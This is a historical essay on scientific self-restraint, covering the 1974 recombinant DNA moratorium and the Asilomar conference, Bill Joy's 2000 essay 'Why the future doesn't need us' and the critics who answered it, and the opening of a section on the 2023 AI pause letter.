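At first hardly anyone could have repeated Berg's work, because it needed six enzymes that probably no other laboratory had together. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that a single restriction enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco cut DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which would join to any other DNA cut the same way. Mertz later said that a bright high-school student might then have managed to make recombinant DNA. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford then used the enzyme to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and cloned the result in *E. coli*.

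Boyer described this in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. Someone remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge in England asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. They found half an hour on the last morning, when many participants had left. Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, Singer and Söll then consulted everyone who had attended. Support for sending a letter was strong, but only a slim majority wanted to publish it in *Science*.

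At Singer's suggestion, the Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He and six others met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. By then biologists were writing and calling to ask for Cohen's plasmid, the only one known to work for cloning. Berg recalled callers who described "some kind of a horror experiment" and had not considered the danger. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist on the committee, said that if the members "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

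Some of the others felt that a moratorium would infringe a scientist's right to choose what to study, and they knew of no new field that had halted a class of experiments. According to Peterson, the closest precedent was the physicists' 1940 agreement to withhold papers on fission, but the physicists had continued the research.

That July, the committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking biologists to halt two kinds of experiments. The first was making plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses, which Berg had planned to do in 1971. The committee could not agree to halt the much larger group of experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and asked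 only that scientists weigh them carefully. It admitted that the halt would delay some worthwhile research and might end some of it.

Cohen and Boyer signed as well, so the inventors of cloning were among those asking others to defer part of it.

### How far the moratorium held

Both the National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, describe the moratorium as universally kept. No American agency was responsible for inspecting laboratories for breaches, so this probably means that no breaches came to light. Some biologists went further than the committee had asked. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama gave up experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a sixteen-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. A company that sold restriction enzymes enclosed a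 printed notice with a shipment to Singer's laboratory, stating that buyers were not to use the enzymes for the deferred experiments.

In Britain the Medical Research Council, the main public funder, in effect banned the experiments. The British public needed little persuading, because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people. But Ephraim Anderson, who studied drug-resistant bacteria in London, wrote to *Nature* that he wished the Americans had been less pompous. The journal had accidentally dropped some words from the committee's letter, which made it look as though the committee wanted to stop his long-standing research as well.

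Biologists did not always keep promises about safety. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had made hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections, and he worried about sending samples to other laboratories. Watson wanted some and threatened to force him to share them. NIH eventually had recipients sign a promise to take precautions, but Fredrickson notes that some of them broke it.

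The moratorium was easier to keep. The field was small, and Berg's committee knew most of the people in it. A biologist who broke the halt would have gained little without publishing the result, and publication would have exposed the breach. The halt covered only part of the field, and the committee had called for a conference early in 1975 to review it. As long as rivals also stopped, nobody lost ground to them, so biologists had less reason to share Joliot's 1939 worry about credit.

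### Four days at Asilomar

The conference took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg decided the final list himself after taking advice. A few of the scientists worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. The journalists had to promise not to publish anything until the meeting ended.

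The field's sharpest critics did not attend the meeting. Pollack turned down his invitation and suggested Jonathan Beckwith instead. Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist, belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. According to the Science History Institute, he declined because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop altogether, though Peterson writes that he was unable to attend. Beckwith proposed a younger member of the group in his place, but the organisers refused. Jonathan King of MIT, another critic, said he had not been invited, but Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore believed he had. Science for the People instead sent an open letter that compared the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes.

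Experts on epidemics were scarce too. When one working group presented its safety rules, Anderson asked members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. The members admitted they had too little experience with such organisms.

Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of medical uses, commercial uses or biological weapons. He also told the participants that they had nobody else to appeal to if they failed to agree. For two days they mostly talked about their research. Between sessions, Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, stood near the only payphone and heard scientists telling their laboratories what to try next. He told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting" the work would be.

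Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without strict rules. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. He objected that nobody could measure the risks, and he did not want rules based on them to stop his research. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that Congress would turn any detailed recommendations into law. Lewis, by contrast, refused to sign his virus working group's report and wanted no experiments with animal-virus DNA until someone had developed safer vectors.

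Accounts differ on what led the participants to agree. Berg later credited the suggestion that they estimate the risk of each type of experiment and apply stricter precautions to riskier ones. Participants could then accept tight rules for tumour viruses and keep light ones for harmless bacteria, rather than choose between freedom and a ban. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, proposed "disarming" the bacteria by breeding strains that would die outside the laboratory. Some participants worked through a night to design a safer virus for carrying genes. Cohen was less impressed and compared the plan to waiting for the Messiah.

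Journalists and historians give more credit to the lawyers, who spoke on the last evening. Singer and her husband, who had organised the panel, had privately asked Capron to shake up the meeting. He told the scientists that setting an acceptable level of risk was an ethical judgement they were not competent to make alone, and that academic freedom did not include freedom to injure people. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that an injured technician or neighbour could sue both the scientist and the university for millions of dollars. He added that the Department of Labor might already have the power to regulate their laboratories.

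The risk scale was something participants could agree on, and the lawyers had given them a reason to do so before they went home. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. They had until noon on Thursday, when the conference centre needed the rooms. Brenner forced an early vote on whether work should resume with appropriate safeguards, and nearly everyone voted in favour. Participants then argued over the details until the lunch bell. Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, although Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg.

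### Matching precautions to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the result as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its central rule was to match containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which was Brenner's idea, makes them unlikely to survive if they get out. Using both means an accident would require two failures. Each level in the table includes the physical measures of the levels above it.

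| Estimated risk | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; restricted entry; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing vectors allowed until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; lower air pressure inside than outside | Only vectors and bacteria with an impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
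| High | Airlocks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Only rigorously tested vectors and bacteria that cannot grow outside the laboratory |

Under these rules Berg could eventually have carried out the step he had given up in 1971, joining SV40 DNA to a bacterial vector and growing it in *E. coli*. This required a moderate-risk laboratory and a disabled strain of the bacterium, and such strains were still being developed. He could have started sooner with a purified piece of the virus shown not to turn cells cancerous. The rules allowed that work with ordinary vectors in a moderate-risk laboratory, and in a low-risk one once safer vectors existed.

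The statement also ruled out some experiments for the time being, even in the best laboratories. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product. The organisers expected to tighten or loosen all the statement's restrictions as they learned more.

The biologists agreed to halt their experiments even though the danger was hard to assess. Grace, who wrote her report to find out whether Asilomar resembled efforts to prepare for advanced AI, concluded that the evidence was speculative and the arguments complicated. Some scientists reasoned from natural selection that altered bacteria would be feeble, while others imagined possible accidents. Judging between these arguments took knowledge of viruses, bacteria and epidemics that most attendees probably lacked. The precautions were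 also expensive, and Grace thinks most of them would have been wasted if the danger was not real. She makes an exception for safer laboratory practice, which Berg later counted among the conference's most important results. She also found that leading researchers had backed the concern about recombinant DNA more strongly than AI researchers backed the concern about AI when she wrote.

### From a vote to a condition of funding

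The day after the conference ended, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money. Permanent guidelines took another sixteen months. In the summer of 1975, with some of its more cautious members absent, the committee approved a draft that many biologists thought weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar. Berg objected, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. The protest counts against the view that scientists had accepted rules only because of the lawyers' threats, since they were demanding stricter rules than a government committee had offered. They may also have feared that weak rules would provoke Congress.

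Fredrickson, whose history of Asilomar is quoted above, became director of NIH that July and so had a stake in the outcome. He thought the public had to have a say before he issued any rules, although many scientists disliked the idea. He revived a dormant advisory committee and invited groups such as Friends of the Earth and the League of Women Voters to its meetings. Only four of its twenty members were scientists familiar with molecular biology. The biologists grew impatient, and one warned him that they were close to mutiny. He issued the guidelines in June 1976, and Peterson dates the resumption of experiments from then, so in practice many biologists waited nearly two years.

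NIH had no legal power to regulate research, so it could impose the guidelines only on its own staff and the scientists it funded, and it relied on committees at their universities to check compliance. This bound most academic biologists, who could not work without federal grants, but a company using its own money could ignore the guidelines. Britain, France and Germany put their rules into law. NIH also funded the research it was policing, and critics could object to the conflict of interest. But it could change guidelines more easily than Congress could change a statute, and it began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978, after further workshops had concluded that the worst fears were unfounded.

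### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and called public hearings for June and July 1976. A transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know the scientists' abbreviations. When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists answered in probabilities, which did not reassure anyone.

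The moratorium had made some residents suspicious. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' willingness to accept limits as an admission of guilt. King, a critic who had not been at Asilomar, testified that a safety committee whose members denied any danger was the last he would trust with his health.

According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the council voted five to four to halt work in the two highest containment classes for three months. Cambridge Day puts the halt at six months. Experiments at lower levels continued, and Science for the People complained that these might be just as dangerous. The council also created a review board of residents, none of them research scientists, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. The board met twice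 a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions.

The council made the recommendations law in February 1977, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Vellucci had proposed a ban, but he too voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. David Clem, a councillor at the time, told GBH News for *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that the ordinance held privately funded laboratories to the standards NIH had set for its own grants. This closed the largest gap in the federal scheme within Cambridge. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws.

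Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research nationally, but all of them failed. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreements among the members and partly to lobbying by scientists who wanted NIH to keep oversight of the research. Many of the biologists who had been willing to stop their own experiments fought to keep Congress from gaining the power to halt them.

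### What the organisers left out

Critics of Asilomar object that its organisers treated a political question as a technical one. In the critics' view, the organisers asked how to do the experiments safely and let scientists answer, but left out whether to do them, who would profit and who might use them to make weapons. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this approach can secure autonomy for scientists in the short run but has ended up producing "reactive distrust".

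The omissions had consequences. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that in 1975 the Soviet Union had just begun a secret biological weapons programme, although a recent international treaty seemed to have settled the matter. Members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. Berg had been furious to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, of a patent application on Cohen and Boyer's cloning method, but almost nobody else there knew about the application. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

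Decades later, Berg told critics that the organisers had deliberately left out subjects such as eugenics and patents. He said time was short and the applications were still speculative, whereas a threat to public health might be immediate. The meeting gives his explanation some support, since the participants barely managed to agree on containment in three and a half days and were unlikely to have settled the other subjects as well.

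Beckwith had tried the broader approach in 1969. After his team isolated a single gene from a bacterium, he and a younger colleague, James Shapiro, called a press conference to denounce their own work and warn that it could be misused for eugenics, among other things. Some scientists wrote angry letters, others were amused, and research went on as before. Besides covering a broader subject than Berg's letter, their warning differed in that it did not propose a particular step for other biologists to take.

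In February 2025 some 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference and took up much of what it had excluded. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists social scientists, regulators, entrepreneurs and artists among them, along with sixty younger people chosen as future leaders. They discussed biological weapons, AI, synthetic cells, the release of altered organisms and public control of biotechnology. The organisers soon gave up on agreeing a single document, even one for each theme, and published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. Cobb, who attended, contrasts this with the 1975 meeting, which had one limited aim that a vote could achieve.

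The comparison favours Berg's narrow agenda, but not decisively, because the 1975 participants also had a moratorium to end, a deadline and a funding agency waiting for their answer, and the 2025 meeting had none of these. The comparison doesn't justify the narrow guest list. The Cambridge board, which had no research scientists, still endorsed most of the biologists' proposals after months of hearings at which critics such as King spoke. The organisers could probably have kept the agenda short and given outsiders a vote, but they would have needed more than four days.

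## Why did Bill Joy's essay of 2000 win attention but not restraint?

In the spring of 2000 Bill Joy asked humanity to permanently give up certain lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whereas Paul Berg's committee had asked for a temporary halt to some experiments. Journalists, lecturers and congressional staff discussed Joy's essay for years, but no government or scientific body adopted his proposal.

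Joy was well known in computing. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he developed a widely used version of the Unix operating system. He later co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, helped create the Java programming language, and co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. He called himself a generalist and was not a geneticist or a nanotechnologist. But he feared that his own work on faster computers might supply the tools for building machines that would replace people.

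In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had heard such talk before, but not from someone whose forecasts he respected. He had also dismissed nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, after physicists told him it might never work. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical.

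### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy's argument starts from a forecast that molecular circuits would keep computers improving, making them about a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this might be enough for an intelligent robot. He also thought engineers would probably learn within twenty years to make assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described assemblers that could cheaply make almost any product, including more assemblers.

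Joy thought these technologies differed from older ones because their products could copy themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". Szilard had seen the same doubling in uranium, but a bomb blows its own fuel apart, which ends the chain reaction, whereas a replicator can continue for as long as it finds material and energy. Joy described three possible disasters of this kind: a plague designed to kill selectively, tiny replicators that consume the living world (nanotechnologists called this "gray goo"), and a species of robots that outcompetes people.

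He also thought that far more people would be able to cause such a disaster. Nuclear weapons had needed scarce materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually needed large programmes. For the new technologies, he wrote, knowledge alone would be enough. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that as biologists and engineers do more of their designing on computers, the barrier to entry falls and eventually disappears. He worried less about a film villain than about an ordinary business venture causing a disaster that nobody had foreseen.

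Joy drew a lesson from the atomic bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos had carried on after Germany's defeat removed their original reason for building it, and the 1946 plan for international control had failed. Yet he considered the bomb a simpler case than the new technologies. Governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories and detect a nuclear test by its radioactivity. Companies, however, were developing the new technologies for profit, and the same discovery might have both medical and military uses.

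Joy considered technical defences and rejected them. Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that the shield might malfunction and attack the biosphere. He thought the only realistic course was relinquishment, which he defined as restricting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

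Joy's example was America's decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the 1972 and 1993 conventions against biological and chemical weapons. The example is weaker than he suggested, because the 1972 convention had no inspectors and did not stop the secret Soviet programme. The Americans had also given up a weapon but kept the science behind it and its civilian uses. Joy admitted that checking on companies would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, some of it online, and that companies would lose privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

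Joy's account of the danger makes his remedy harder to carry out. If knowledge alone can cause a catastrophe, one group that continues in secret can defeat a ban that everyone else obeys, and inspectors have no uranium mine or enrichment plant to look for. Joy seems to have recognized this difficulty, as he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development and told Walker that society did not yet have the institutions to make such a choice.

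Joy also did not specify which experiments should stop or who should decide. His immediate request was for a wider discussion. He had raised the subject twice at Aspen Institute events, and he proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957.

### The attention he got

Markoff's report appeared on 13 March, as the magazine was going on sale. Markoff explained that earlier warnings of this kind had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Kurzweil also thought that Joy's warnings were not entirely new and that people noticed them because of who he was. Kurzweil compared the effect to that of the currency speculator George Soros criticising capitalism. Salon (2000) said Joy was on a "crusade", and CNN interviewed him.

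*Wired*'s readers were more sympathetic to Joy's essay than the magazine's usual enthusiasm for technology might suggest. The July issue had about ten pages of letters from 85 people. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), whose writer disliked the essay, reports with disappointment that most of the letters were favourable. *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000) reports that the magazine *Brill's Content* put Joy on its list of influential people that November because of the essay. Kilty read the essay because of the listing and was unimpressed.

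Universities took an interest too. Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy opened a public lecture series in Princeton that October, and a Canadian law course included a Globe and Mail article about him in its readings. In Washington, a science policy yearbook for 2001 reprinted the whole essay with several replies, according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. The best evidence that legislators had noticed is the staff briefing for a congressional hearing, published in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). It summarised the essay and stated that many experts had dismissed it as science fiction, but that it "did energize a debate".

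Joy's part in causing the debate is harder to establish. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press and found 183 in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They thought the essay was perhaps as important to this growth as the field's progress and the launch of a large federal research programme, also in 2000. Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey*, about a swarm of murderous nanorobots, followed in 2002. The counts cannot show how much each of these contributed, and many of the articles reported laboratory breakthroughs without mentioning any danger.

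### What his critics answered

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a Berkeley researcher, replied in April with *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he foresaw the technology but not the people who would slow it down. Their examples were nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had since slowed the industry to a crawl. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

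This is a good objection to Joy's claim that the world had "no plan, no control, no brakes". But the relinquishment, treaties and professional codes he recommended are themselves social brakes. Brown and Duguid's examples also depend on people having time to react. Their list of nuclear power's opponents includes the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, who had already lived through accidents. Joy argued that the first accident with a replicator might leave nobody able to learn from it. Nor would the kind of boycott that can hurt a seed company deter someone making a virus at home.

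In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) argued that nothing replicates independently of its surroundings. Their example was an Australasian seaweed that had spread across the sea floor off France because it found a suitable place without predators. An artificial replicator would at first survive only in a carefully controlled laboratory, so people could contain it by controlling the laboratory. This dependence makes an accidental outbreak of gray goo much less likely, but an engineered human virus already has a suitable environment in its hosts. Against such a virus, Brown and Duguid relied on people organising to fight it, and they accepted that the damage could still be great.

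They also warned that exaggerating a threat does harm. Thomas Malthus had calculated that by 2000 the population would grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold and food kept pace, but meanwhile his argument had helped justify harsh treatment of the poor. Still, they thanked Joy for raising the alarm, because they thought people respond to such warnings and so help prevent the predicted harm.

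Kurzweil, whose conversation had started Joy worrying, defended Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible, but he objected to Joy's remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nanotechnology was the result of miniaturisation in every branch of engineering, so nobody could give it up as a single field. He thought a broad ban would drive the work underground, leave it to less responsible people, and deny treatments to the sick. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. For example, engineers could agree never to build a machine able to replicate in a natural environment. They could also leave the copying instructions out of each machine and send them from a secure central computer, a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture.

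Kurzweil took Joy to be calling for an end to whole fields, but the essay is less definite. Joy wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge", and he called rice engineered to contain vitamin A probably a good thing. On that reading the two men disagreed mainly about how much to give up, as Kurzweil himself said. Kurzweil's narrower rules have an advantage over Joy's because an engineer can tell whether a design breaks them. But they would restrain only people who agreed to follow them, and Joy was most afraid of accidents and of people who would not follow them.

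Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a reassuring test case, because they replicate and yet defences had kept their damage below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He conceded that software viruses do not usually kill anyone, but expected people to defend themselves harder against something that did. But an average loss is a poor guide to the risk Joy feared, which was a single event from which there would be no recovery.

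The philosopher Max More was much harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, but he overstated his charge that Joy knew nothing of earlier work. More wrote that Joy gave no credit to the Foresight Institute's planning for dangers. However, Joy mentioned the institute and its purpose, and had spoken at its 1989 conference. He also discussed Drexler's chapter on dangers, though he found its safeguards naive. More was right that Joy left out some practical proposals, including Merkle's design and Drexler's suggestion that nanomachines should stop working without some rare ingredient.

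More's best argument, which did not depend on what Joy had read, was that six billion people would never all agree to forgo technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. If only the responsible ones did, they would be disarming themselves. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are far easier to detect. More concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster and work on defences. Joy had no good answer to the first part of this argument, though he could reply that faster development also creates the dangerous knowledge sooner.

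Better forecasts could not have settled the whole disagreement. More wrote that relinquishment would not necessarily be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued seeking knowledge and transcending human limits above mere survival. Most of Joy's opponents did not go that far.

Sid Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, objected in July that Joy's list was too short. He wrote that computing had already created moral problems, such as whether to implant tracking chips in children. He disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but did not explain why self-replication should worry people less. He mainly argued that engineers have a duty to consider the social consequences of their work, and he ended by urging them to join the debate. In this way, a scientist could endorse Joy's discussion without accepting any limit on research.

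Other responses relied more on ridicule. Virginia Postrel's review, *Joy, to the World*, ran under the line "A techno-celebrity's childish manifesto", a judgement of the writer that doesn't help estimate the danger. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightened them, and that they usually claimed the next generation was really different. That is a fair reason to start sceptical, but it does not show that replicating machines would be like earlier technologies.

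### Nanotechnology after Joy

The American government was already planning to expand nanotechnology research before Joy published his essay. An interagency group began work in 1998, and the National Science and Technology Council's *Nanotechnology Research Directions* (1999) set out a ten-year vision for research. The resulting National Nanotechnology Initiative started with $270 million in 2000, and by 2004 annual federal spending on the field Joy wanted to limit had more than tripled to $961 million.

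Nanotechnology's promoters had advertised it as a revolution that would give people unprecedented control over matter. Joy accepted that promise and drew a frightening conclusion from it. According to Bennett and Sarewitz, some of the field's advocates responded that self-replicating nanorobots were impossible, while others argued that nobody could stop the research.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made the first argument most forcefully. At a September 2000 government workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology, he called such robots "an impossible, childish fantasy", according to the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. Drexler later complained, in a passage excerpted under the heading *Bill Joy*, that Joy had "inadvertently set me up for attack".

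Besides insulting the idea, Smalley raised chemical objections to it. He argued in 2001 that a robot arm placing individual atoms would need "fingers" that were themselves made of atoms, and these would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction takes place. They would also be sticky, because the atom being moved would bond to them. In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler answered that his assemblers would not need such fingers and would instead bring reactive molecules together in the right positions. He cited the machinery of living cells as evidence that molecular machines can build complicated things. Smalley replied that enzymes, the proteins that carry out a cell's chemistry, work in water and cannot make most of the materials engineers want, and neither man persuaded the other.

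Bennett and Sarewitz speculated that the critics had another reason for arguing so energetically: "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible." The timing fits, since Drexler's idea had been in print for fourteen years before the government's scientists attacked it so persistently. But a motive for wanting a conclusion does not make it false, and Smalley's objections were about real chemistry. However, they addressed only one of Joy's three dangers. An engineered plague requires no nanorobot, because viruses and bacteria already replicate. Discrediting the nanorobot nevertheless removed Joy's scenario from most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's social effects.

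Officials did pay for research on those effects, but the idea predated Joy's essay. The Human Genome Project had funded work on ethical, legal and social questions for a decade, and officials copied that approach for the nanotechnology initiative. The presidential committee that Joy co-chaired had also recommended similar research for computing in 1999. He may therefore have influenced this policy more through the committee than through his essay, although Bennett and Sarewitz list several precedents and do not say which mattered most.

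The research was also small in scale. The House briefing cites a National Academy of Sciences review that found the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on social implications for 2001 but received few and funded none. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that the foundation spent about $10 million on such work over the first four years, less than 0.4 per cent of total federal spending on nanotechnology. The research was partly meant to protect the field's reputation. Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* reported in 2004 that policymakers and scientists hoped to anticipate pitfalls and "head off a publicity fiasco".

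Kurzweil and the president of the Foresight Institute testified at the House hearing in April 2003, but Joy did not. Kurzweil repeated that nanotechnology was not a single field that anyone could relinquish. The bill under discussion included research on ethical and social concerns, "insofar as possible" within the main programmes. President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act that December. The Act required research on social concerns, but its main purpose was to authorise billions of dollars for developing the technology.

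By then officials were mostly concerned that tiny manufactured particles might be toxic, a possibility Joy had barely mentioned. The ETC Group, an activist organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, had been warning about nanotechnology's health and environmental risks since 1999. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported seeing no evidence that self-replicating nanomachines were possible. The academies recommended that laboratories and factories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous and keep them out of waste as far as they could. This was a specific precaution against a danger that toxicologists could test for in animals, and it owed more to the ETC Group's concerns than to Joy's.

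Joy deserves some credit for making nanotechnology's dangers a public subject and for forcing its promoters to answer questions they had not expected. The research money and the 2003 act had other origins, and neither restrained the work he feared. Officials responded far more to public anxiety about self-replication than to the danger of self-replication itself, so they did not heed him in the sense used here.

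### Joy after the essay

Joy left Sun in September 2003. He told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he stood by everything he had written and that few of the criticisms were well considered. He said the most interesting ones were about what needed to be done. He had deliberately left out solutions because the essay "wouldn't have been as striking" with them. The essay drew attention to the danger, but the short list of suggestions he published soon afterwards in the *Washington Post* received little, which he regretted.

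He also drafted two books and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought unnecessary after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second was to prescribe remedies, but he was not satisfied with the ones he had. He still wanted scientific communities to police themselves, but he answered "Catastrophe" when Reiss asked what would make them accept limits.

In 2005 Joy became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, where he invested in new technology, particularly for clean energy. This was consistent with his earlier position, since he had never proposed giving up technology in general, but he knew it did nothing to bring about relinquishment. In a later talk, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, he described using technology to help with education, the environment and pandemics, but said that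 more technology could not solve the problem of managing technology.

Powerful AI has given the essay new readers. Intelligent machines were one of Joy's original three dangers, though the dispute over nanorobots had largely drawn attention away from them. Aeon's *Techno-pipe dreams* compares superintelligent AI today with the gray goo of the late 1990s, as a creation that might get out of control and bring about humanity's downfall. A sceptic can use the comparison to suggest that the fear of AI will fade as the fear of gray goo did. However, Brown and Duguid dismissed intelligent machines in 2000 partly because robots could not "learn in any significant way", and that objection no longer holds.

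## What did the 2023 statements on AI and extinction achieve?

In spring 2023, people who build or study AI gave three public warnings in ten weeks: an open letter asking for a pause, a leading researcher's departure from Google, and a one-sentence statement about human extinction. By early November the British government had held an international summit on AI safety, and the American president had ordered the largest developers to report on their models. No company stopped training for the six months the letter's signatories wanted. Both the warnings and the official interest followed the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so governments would probably have done some of this without the warnings.

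### Three warnings in ten weeks

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, dated its open letter eight days later. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

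The signatories also wanted lasting changes, including new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-made material, and public money for safety research. They presented the dangers as questions, such as whether people should "automate away all the jobs", and gave their evidence only in a footnote listing books and papers. To justify the timing, they quoted OpenAI's statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training new systems, and argued that this point had arrived.

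Some readers took the letter as a call to stop AI research. The Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it did not want to ban research in general or withdraw products already on the market, and that the proposed pause would affect very few developers.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter in the first days, and by early May there were over 27,000. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Elon Musk signed, as did several researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some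 time, but nobody outside the company could check this or hold him to it.

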